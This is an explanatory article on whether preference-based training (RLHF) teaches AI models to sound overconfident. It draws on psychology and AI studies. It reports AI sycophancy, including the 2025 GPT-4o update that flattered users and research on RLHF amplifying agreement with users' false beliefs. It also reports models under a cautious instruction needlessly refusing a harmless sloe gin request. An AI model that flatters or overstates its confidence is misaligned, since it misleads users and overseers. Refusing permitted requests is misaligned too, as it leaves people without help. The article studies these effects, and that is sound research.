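# Whether human preference ratings push AI models toward confident, single-explanation answers

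## How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

Preference-based training tunes an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt, records which one the person thinks is better, collects many of these choices, and adjusts the model to write more of the kind of answer people choose. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Preference-based training remains standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data among the materials for that model's later training.

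Training on human preference ratings teaches a model to produce whatever raters favor, and accuracy is only part of that. Raters may also favor answers that sound confident or give a single, simple explanation. If they do, the model could come to sound more confident, and give simpler explanations, than the evidence justifies. By contrast, OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways an assistant can reduce the impact of its errors.

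### From two answers to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and at that stage it handles conversation poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Lambert divides this further training into imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result. In this account, preference tuning mostly changes style. Tone is part of style, so this is the natural stage to look for a bias toward confidence.

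The process starts with a preference rating, in which a paid or volunteer rater judges which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly keep only which answer won. (Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.) With only the winner recorded, a rater who found two answers nearly equal and chose the more confident-sounding one leaves the same record as a rater who found the other answer plainly wrong. The record also doesn't show whether the winning answer was correct, since the rater may have been choosing between two false answers.

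No rater could read every answer a model writes during tuning, so developers train a stand-in. This is the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

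Suppose answer A scores 2.4 and answer B scores 1.4. The gap is 1, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the matching gap is about 0.41.

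Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". It gives each answer a single score, which, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, describes helpfulness, honesty and other qualities as compressed into one number. If raters have treated confidence and accuracy as exchangeable, an answer can therefore make up for lower accuracy by sounding more confident.

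During tuning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

Tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose the confident version of an answer 60% of the time when nothing else differs, and a reward model learns this exactly, scoring confident answers 0.41 higher. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If it writes four, and each is equally likely to be confident or hedged but otherwise equal, it keeps a confident draft unless all four are hedged. It therefore gives a confident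 answer in 15 cases out of 16, or about 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning shifts the odds more gradually, by an amount that depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for the reward, but it can also amplify a mild preference into a strong one.

### Tone, calibration and the number of causes

A hedge is wording that lowers a claim's stated certainty ("possibly", "I think"), and a strengthener is wording that raises it ("I am certain", "undoubtedly"). *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) says that Lakoff first defined hedges in 1975 as words that loosen a thing's membership of a category, and that some linguists classify "I think" separately, as a shield for the speaker. Here "hedge" covers both kinds, which some papers call "weakeners".

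A plain statement is a claim with neither a hedge nor a strengthener. Readers do not seem to treat plain statements as neutral. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people relied on them about as often as on claims with strengtheners. An answer's assertiveness, meaning how sure it sounds to a reader whatever its accuracy, therefore depends partly on whether it leaves out hedges.

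Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate at which claims prove right. Someone who is "90% sure" of each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about ninety are right, and overconfident if only sixty are. Confidence can also be implied, so a long run of plain statements with many errors is overconfident even if it includes no percentages.

A single-explanation answer gives one cause or story where the evidence supports several, while a many-factor answer gives several and indicates how much weight each deserves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls thinkers who apply one big idea hedgehogs and thinkers who combine many ideas foxes, labels from an Isaiah Berlin essay that drew on a line by the Greek poet Archilochus. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Cognitive style*, Tetlock concluded that foxes tend to be more accurate and better calibrated.

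That finding makes it tempting to treat a confident tone, poor calibration and a single cause as one fault. A small example helps to separate them. A shopkeeper asks an AI model, "Why did this shop's sales fall last month?" During that month roadworks closed the street for two weeks, the shop raised its prices, and a rival opened around the corner. The records do not settle which mattered most. Here are four possible answers:

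| | One cause | Several causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "The roadworks caused the fall." | "The roadworks, the price rise and the new rival caused the fall, and the roadworks did most of it." |
| **Hedged** | "I think the roadworks may have caused the fall." | "The roadworks probably did most of it, but the price rise and the new rival may have contributed." |

The rows of the table differ in tone, and the columns differ in the number of causes given. The table omits calibration because it can only be measured across many claims. A rater comparing two of these answers can see how sure each one sounds and how many causes it names, but can't tell from them whether the model is right as often as its tone suggests.

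A confident answer that names one cause can be well calibrated. Suppose the shop's daily takings had dropped on the morning the street closed and recovered on the day it reopened. The roadworks would then explain nearly all of the fall, and the evidence would support saying "The roadworks caused the fall." Hedged answers would mislead readers in this case by expressing more doubt than the evidence justified. If readers take such confident statements to mean "about 90% sure", the statements are well calibrated when about nine in ten of them prove right.

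Given the original facts, the hedged answer with one cause is right to lower its stated certainty with "I think" and "may". But it leaves out the other possible explanations, so a shopkeeper who reads it has only the roadworks to consider and might reasonably wait for the street to reopen and leave the prices alone. An answer that names several causes can also be overconfident. The confident answer in the right-hand column asserts that three separate things contributed and ranks one above the others, and all of that has to be true for the answer to be right.

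The distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. If raters choose "The roadworks caused the fall" over the hedged answer with three causes, they may prefer its tone, its simplicity, or just that it is a third as long.

### Four links

The claim is that people favour answers that sound confident or give a single explanation, that their preference ratings record this, that reward models learn it from the ratings, and that training against the reward models amplifies it. Each part can be false even if the others are true, and the whole claim may be true for confident tone but not for the number of causes an answer gives.

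People might not favour confident, single-explanation answers at all, or might favour them in some settings and distrust them in others. Even where people do favour them, the ratings may not show it, because raters follow instructions. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, and the company intended the document to guide the trainers who work on RLHF. A rater who follows such guidance may mark down a confident tone they would have liked as a customer. Raters may also prefer confident answers because those answers are more often correct, in which case the preference is not a bias.

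Rater errors matter more when raters share them, because individual quirks tend to cancel out over many ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if working conditions shift raters' judgement in the same direction, and the shift persists through training, it could plausibly affect the finished model's behaviour. A shared preference for confident prose could affect the model in the same way.

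Even when raters prefer confident answers in most comparisons, this does not guarantee that those answers score higher on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and the same mathematics applies here. For example, ten confident drafts might each be compared with the same hedged answer. Nine beat it 60% of the time, but the tenth states a glaring error as fact and loses 99% of the time. The confident drafts win 54% of all comparisons, yet by the Bradley-Terry formula their average score is about 0.09 below that of the hedged answer, because the tenth draft's very low score outweighs the small leads of the other nine. Very light tuning on these scores would make the model slightly less confident, while heavier tuning would make it more confident because it concentrates on the top-scoring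 drafts.

According to an analysis by Shapira and colleagues, training makes a behaviour more common only if, among the answers the model already gives, those showing the behaviour tend to earn higher reward. Training also has little room to change a behaviour if the model nearly always behaves one way already. To test the direction of the effect, they used prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so the same kind of training can strengthen or weaken a bad habit, depending on the scores. The experiment measured agreement and did not directly test confidence.

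Commercial developers rarely tune a model on one reward alone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, taken together, had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so the episode is at best suggestive evidence that users' approval can affect a model's behaviour. It is also an example of a developer's other rewards preventing that effect for as long as they carried enough weight.

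A model could learn to sound overconfident from its pretraining text, or from the example answers it imitated before raters compared any answers, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that preference ratings caused it. To show that they did, researchers would need to find the bias in raters' choices and trace it through the reward model's scores into the tuned model.

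## How people respond to confident and hedged advice

People often trust a confident adviser more than an equally accurate cautious one. But this preference depends on how the cautious adviser expresses doubt and whether the listener ever learns who was right. Psychologists learned much of this from experiments with human advisers. These experiments are relevant to preference ratings because a rater choosing between two answers is in a similar position to a client choosing between two advisers.

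### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) describes three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each stated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate judgments and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme judgments and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to an early press release about the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

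Two advisers can be equally accurate but differ in calibration, because a forecast has both a direction and a degree of confidence. If one adviser gives each of a group of stocks a 95% chance of rising and another gives each a 70% chance, both are predicting that the stocks will rise. But if only about 70% of them do, the first adviser is overconfident.

Price and Stone attribute the preference to what they call the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct calls students thought each had made. So students who preferred the more confident adviser thought they were choosing the more accurate one. If raters make the same mistake, telling them to choose the more accurate answer won't remove the bias, because they will believe they are already doing so.

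Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, also found that advisers in experimental markets were overconfident and that this helped them sell their advice. It helped both when advisers competed for customers and when each was paired with one customer. Competition made them more overconfident, even in a market where some advisers were better than others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* relays a 2009 New Scientist report on how Moore's market worked. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In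 later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The trend toward more precise answers disappeared when buyers could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser.

That last result is a reason for concern about preference ratings, because raters compare answers side by side and pick a winner. To benefit from sounding sure, an answer only has to sound surer than the other one. The incentive is similar to the one in Moore's market, although the advisers there adjusted their own answers to win sales, while in preference-based training an algorithm makes the adjustment.

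### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express doubt by describing their own state of mind ("I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win") or by describing the game ("The home team has a 70% chance of winning"). They could say the second with complete assurance.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure", as earlier research would suggest. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability, or calling one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

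This tolerance had limits. People liked stated probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than ones close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. They also disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. This second exception matters for AI models because they are far more likely to hedge with words like "probably" than with percentages. Expressions of certainty may also be more credible when they describe the world than when they describe the speaker, according to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*.

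Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured whether people act on advice rather than whether they like it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made forecasts, mostly about sports, and earned bonuses for accuracy. After making a forecast, each person saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies they could then submit that guess in place of their own. Some saw only the best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range followed the advice more, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The pattern held for good and poor advice, for wider and narrower ranges, and whether or not people knew the adviser's record.

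A range gives information as well as expressing uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that someone whose own guess falls outside the range may conclude that the guess was unreasonable. The result is therefore weak evidence that people like uncertainty for its own sake, but strong evidence against the view that any admission of uncertainty reduces an adviser's influence. If raters behave like these forecasters, they will penalise "I'm not sure" and tolerate "somewhere between 30 and 60".

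The preference for confidence may also depend on who the raters are. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a greater "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, leaned more toward the overconfident adviser. The two measures aren't identical, but the results leave open whether more thoughtful raters would weaken the preference.

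### When errors come to light

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes a version with two witnesses to a car accident. People at first believed the confident witness more. After people learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

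MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney offer a way to reconcile this with the confidence heuristic, which it seems to contradict. Without other information, people presume that confidence is a sign of being right. Once they have evidence about how well a person's confidence matches the facts, they use that instead.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, put the two accounts to a direct test. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs and gave each participant one fictional adviser. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure that a weight lay within a particular ten-pound band, and unconfident advisers 30% sure. For five photographs in a row the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight after each one. Participants later rated their advisers' credibility:

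| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| **Always wrong** | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisers a little and hurt inaccurate ones more. How far participants moved their estimates toward the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, and confidence made no significant difference. So people who can see the results are fairly good at not being misled by confidence.

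### Confident advice from AI models

Researchers can compare a reader's confidence in an AI model's answer with the probability the model itself assigns to that answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to possible answers, or to the word "true" when they asked it whether its answer was correct. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not those probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

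Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations the models wrote by default. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did. If readers take plain statements as confident, as people seemed to in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, the explanations could have led participants to overestimate accuracy even without strengtheners. The choice of questions may have made the overestimate larger. The researchers picked questions to cover the range from low to high internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them, and participants may reasonably have expected better.

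In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of the explanation and the certainty of its opening words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. An answer that lists several causes could therefore gain credibility just by being longer, whatever people think of complicated explanations. The certainty of the wording also affected how likely people thought the answer was to be correct. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with doubtful words for doubtful answers, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hedge can thus tell readers about the model's internal confidence, which they could not otherwise see.

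Confidence cues outside the text of an answer have had smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about whether experts agreed, which the researchers assigned without regard to whether the answer was correct. Among people who saw one of these signs, high-confidence answers scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Whether the answer was actually correct made almost exactly the same small difference.

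The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust in correct answers rose, trust in incorrect ones fell sharply, and the differences between types of indicator disappeared. This comparison was between types such as labels, percentages and sources, with high-confidence and low-confidence versions combined, so it can't show that the level of confidence stopped mattering. Trust fell further after high-confidence answers (by 0.57 points on average, against 0.41 after low-confidence ones). Warren and colleagues interpret this as people judging confident errors harshly. Part of the difference may arise because people tended to rate high-confidence answers more favourably at first, which left more room for trust to drop.

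A more basic problem is that the eight users they interviewed disagreed about what an AI model's "confidence" means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as faithfulness to a source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to.

AI advice can also make people surer of themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without access to AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for its advice declined 6%. In a later experiment, without money at stake, access to the AI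 raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones improved accuracy somewhat, but participants still hardly ever declined.

In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, which is closest to the position of a rater, who can't avoid reading the answers. When nothing was at stake, the share of questions that people declined dropped from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had advice, not how sure it sounded, so a confident tone can't explain their results. The results suggest that a rater who would have admitted to knowing nothing about a question may feel qualified to judge it after reading an answer.

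Some AI systems express doubt by giving no answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or openly abstained on some. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice equal, so the higher acceptance among self-described experts wasn't due to better advice or well-chosen abstentions. Abstaining differs from hedging, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts and novices would rate hedged answers alike.

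### Informative and uninformative hedges

Favouring the confident answer is reasonable if confident answers are more often right. For example, a model might state 60 answers plainly and get 54 right, and hedge another 40 and get 20 right. Its plain answers would be right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 50%, so a reader would have good reason to trust the plain ones more.

Now suppose the same model puts "I think" in front of all 100 answers. It is still right 74 times, but the reader can no longer tell the safer answers from the doubtful ones, just as they couldn't if the model dropped every hedge. Because the hedge appears on every answer, the reader loses nothing by ignoring it or preferring an answer without it.

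What a hedge tells the reader depends on how much more often it accompanies wrong answers than right ones. In terms of odds,

odds of an error, given a hedge = odds of an error × P(hedge if wrong) / P(hedge if right)

In the first case, the model hedged 20 of its 26 wrong answers (77%) and 20 of its 74 right ones (27%), so the odds of error were about 2.8 times as high for a hedged answer as for its answers overall. When it hedged every answer, both percentages were 100 and the ratio was 1, so readers could not use the hedges to judge which answers were more likely to be wrong.

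Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested both kinds of hedge in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece to an AI model, and the model picks one and places it. The person can't see the model's board. The 210 participants read these exchanges, judged whether the model had picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

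The researchers then rewrote the messages to include a precise description of the chosen piece. Using the answer key, they also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants who saw these messages accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. Part of the effect came from the description, which on its own lowered participants' average estimate that a move was correct from 78 to 67 out of 100. Adding the hedges lowered it to 56.

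Real systems have no answer key to show them where to hedge, so another group saw the same hedges on the moves for which the model's reported uncertainty was highest. For the moves in this study, the model's reported beliefs were no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Participants thought the model sounded about as unsure as it had with the well-placed hedges (57 against 59 out of 100), but they didn't make better decisions. Participants responded to the tone in both cases, but it carried information only when the hedges were well placed.

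Current methods also struggle to place hedges where the errors are. Poelitz and colleagues examined a larger set of moves across three models, including GPT-5.5. They calculated that hedging whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would catch 57 to 68% of wrong moves but also flag 41 to 48% of right ones. By the formula above, such a hedge would multiply the odds of an error by at most 1.7. This is a weak signal, so a rater can reasonably give it little weight.

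Softened wording can also hide something the reader needs to know. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how English, German and Chinese speakers reacted when models responded to false statements, looking in particular at responses that were indirect or that mixed correction with agreement. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was false. When the evidence is clear, a rater has good reason to prefer a blunt correction.

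A rater may reasonably favour confident answers because they are right more often than hedged ones in the model's current output. If training then makes the model state nearly everything confidently, confidence stops being a sign of accuracy, even if raters continue to trust it.

### What raters never find out

Sah and colleagues' second experiment comes close to a rater's situation. They gave 377 people the same weight-guessing task, but only some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. Without that feedback, participants rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), and the advisers' actual accuracy had no detectable effect. Participants with a confident adviser moved their estimates 93% of the way to the advice, compared with 60% for those with an unconfident adviser. When errors were visible, the preference for confident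 advisers had disappeared or reversed.

A third group could get feedback on a photograph by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery. Of the people with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. The adviser's confidence discouraged people from checking, much as it did for the chatbot user who took high confidence to mean that the work was done.

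Raters usually record a choice and move on without learning which answer was right. They can look things up, but this takes time, and if they act like the participants who could buy feedback, they will check the confident answers least. They would then be more likely to miss a confident error than a hedged one. Even a rater who checks an answer learns little about the model's calibration, because a typical comparison shows two answers without the model's track record.

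Buyers in Moore's market kept paying for confidence after seeing advisers fail, so feedback doesn't always remove the preference for confident advice. But Sah and colleagues give good reason to expect this preference to be strongest on questions that raters can't answer themselves or quickly check, which are also the questions where a developer most needs accurate ratings.

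## What raters choose when AI answers differ in confidence

Three studies, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, together suggest that people penalise AI answers a little for expressing doubt. The evidence that people reward emphatic certainty is much weaker. In all three studies, the effect of confidence is hard to isolate because AI answers that differ in confidence usually differ in other ways too. A model that expresses doubt may also write less, dodge the question or be wrong more often. Psychologists can avoid this problem with fictional advisers by giving them the same record and varying only how sure they sound.

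### Cautious answers and bad answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI answers with instructions that raters never saw. Five language models, all now long outdated, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One instruction told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well, and another told it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no special instruction. One group of paid raters scored the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and complex each answer was.

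Scores for assertiveness and quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is hard to interpret because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, assertive answers might be better, or raters might find good answers more assertive. The wording of the question makes the second possibility more likely, because raters gave a single score for how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Good answers tend to be persuasive, so some correlation would appear even if tone had no effect on the quality scores.

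Comparing the instructions avoids this difficulty because the researchers set the tone themselves. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than answers written without a special instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. Most of the gap between assertive and cautious answers therefore came from raters penalizing caution.

But the cautious instruction also raised the share of answers that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate experiment in the same paper, refusals lowered overall scores more than any of the nine other kinds of error, so they could account for much of the penalty. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and raters generally preferred longer answers until repetition set in.

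One example from the paper shows that these answers were far from well-judged hedging. Asked how to make sloe gin under the cautious instruction, Cohere's Command 52B wrote that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. Llama 2 13B Chat cited the risk of encouraging something harmful or illegal and recommended a professional. Neither gave a sloe gin recipe. Someone who prefers an answer with a recipe may not object to doubt. A fairer test would compare two copies of a good recipe, one with an added note that the steeping time varies and that three months is only a rough guide.

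The results on errors are more convincing, partly because Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of them. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the raters':

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| **None** | 4.3% | 20.3% |
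| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers found errors in about eleven times as many assertive answers as the raters did, but in less than twice as many cautious answers. Raters missed these errors even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

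If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five instructions, each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most, so the exact ratios are imprecise. The researchers also labeled the answers themselves, knowing what they were testing, and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the pattern fits the weight-guessing experiments, in which confident advice discouraged checking.

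Raters also struggled to judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad first impression apparently affected their other ratings. A cautious tone could have the same effect, which would explain why raters overestimated how error-prone the cautious answers were compared with the others.

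Hosking and colleagues also report evidence, which they call preliminary, that RLHF may make models sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command, which Cohere had tuned on preference scores in a different way. The two models differ in too many respects for this comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF. Command's results do show that an answer can score well for quality without sounding especially assertive.

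### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues went to the preference datasets themselves. They examined four public ones, which contained web-researched answers and summaries from OpenAI, conversations from Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection, and a set named "synthetic". Each record pairs a chosen text with a rejected one, so the researchers could count how often hedges and strengtheners appeared on each side:

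| | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts | Times chosen, per 100 texts containing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedge** | 5.02% | 4.47% | 47 |
| **Strengthener** | 2.95% | 2.72% | 48 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because every pair contributes one chosen and one rejected text. If hedges made no difference, the figure would be 50. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to prefer strengtheners, but raters slightly disfavoured them too.

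In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners (words that express certainty). They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Raters therefore picked the hedged text in roughly 46 to 48 of every 100 comparisons with either alternative, whether the reported figures are relative differences or percentage points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

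The cause of the penalty is less clear than its size, because the texts in a pair were written separately and could differ in any number of ways. One of the hedges that models produced most often in the researchers' other tests was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to a refusal. A summary might contain "I'm not sure" because the person it describes was unsure. The three gaps are also inconsistent. If raters prefer plain texts to strengthened ones by 9% and strengthened ones to hedged ones by 8%, they should prefer plain texts to hedged ones by about 17%, but that gap is only 9%. Chance or other differences between the texts must be affecting at least one of the comparisons.

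Hedged texts may also have been less accurate. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. Nearly half the confident answers were wrong, which is serious overconfidence, but a rater choosing between a confident answer and a hedged one would still have had a better chance of being right with the confident one. The dataset counts can't show whether raters disliked the hedges themselves or the weaker answers in which hedges appear.

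### The dataset named "synthetic"

Zhou and colleagues describe the choices in these datasets as human judgements, which is doubtful for the synthetic set. The open-source project OpenAssistant trained a reward model on the same four datasets and tested it on pairs held back from training. According to OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the model identified the labelled winner in 61.57% of the web-answer pairs, 71.47% of the summary pairs, 69.25% of the Anthropic pairs and 99.88% of the synthetic pairs.

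A near-perfect score suggests that the labels follow a simple rule, such as always treating one model's answer as better than a weaker model's, because people's choices between two reasonable answers are rarely that predictable. In that case, the synthetic pairs contain no information about what raters like. They would make the human penalty on hedges look larger than it is if the weaker model hedged more often, and smaller if it hedged less often. Repeating the count without the synthetic set would show whether this happened, which Zhou and colleagues' percentages can't show because they combine all four datasets.

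The same doubt applies to the reward model, which learned from all four sets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities followed by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time, but in the datasets they did so in little more than half of comparisons. The most likely reason is that the researchers scored only openings, none of which named a capital, while the reward model had learned from complete texts. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a hedge inside a full answer. The order of the scores is still informative because it matches the datasets, with plain statements first and hedges last. The reward model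 marked down almost any comment on confidence, including strengtheners, which it put further below plain statements than it put hedges below strengtheners.

This ordering could explain another result from the same paper. Zhou and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, again asking them to express their certainty. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, used more hedges than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 that had also learned from example answers. The versions with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges, which is odd if raters don't favour strengtheners. But the prompts pushed the models to say something about their confidence, which made a plain statement less of an option, and strengtheners had a higher reward than hedges.

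The comparison is limited evidence about RLHF because OpenAI's versions of GPT-3 may have differed in more than one step of training, and the tuned Llama 2 models had learned from examples as well as from preferences. The effect also varied between developers. Among the nine models in the main test, Claude 2 balanced strengtheners and hedges more evenly than the GPT and Llama 2 chat models did.

### Relying on an answer and preferring it

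Zhou and colleagues devised a trivia game in which 25 people in the United States saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent gave only the opening words of an answer, and participants decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on the agent 89% of the time when its opening words expressed confidence, 86% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they expressed uncertainty.

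The low figure for hedges comes largely from openings that express doubt twice, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Milder wording did much better:

| Marvin's opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It's highly likely it's" | 77% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
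| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

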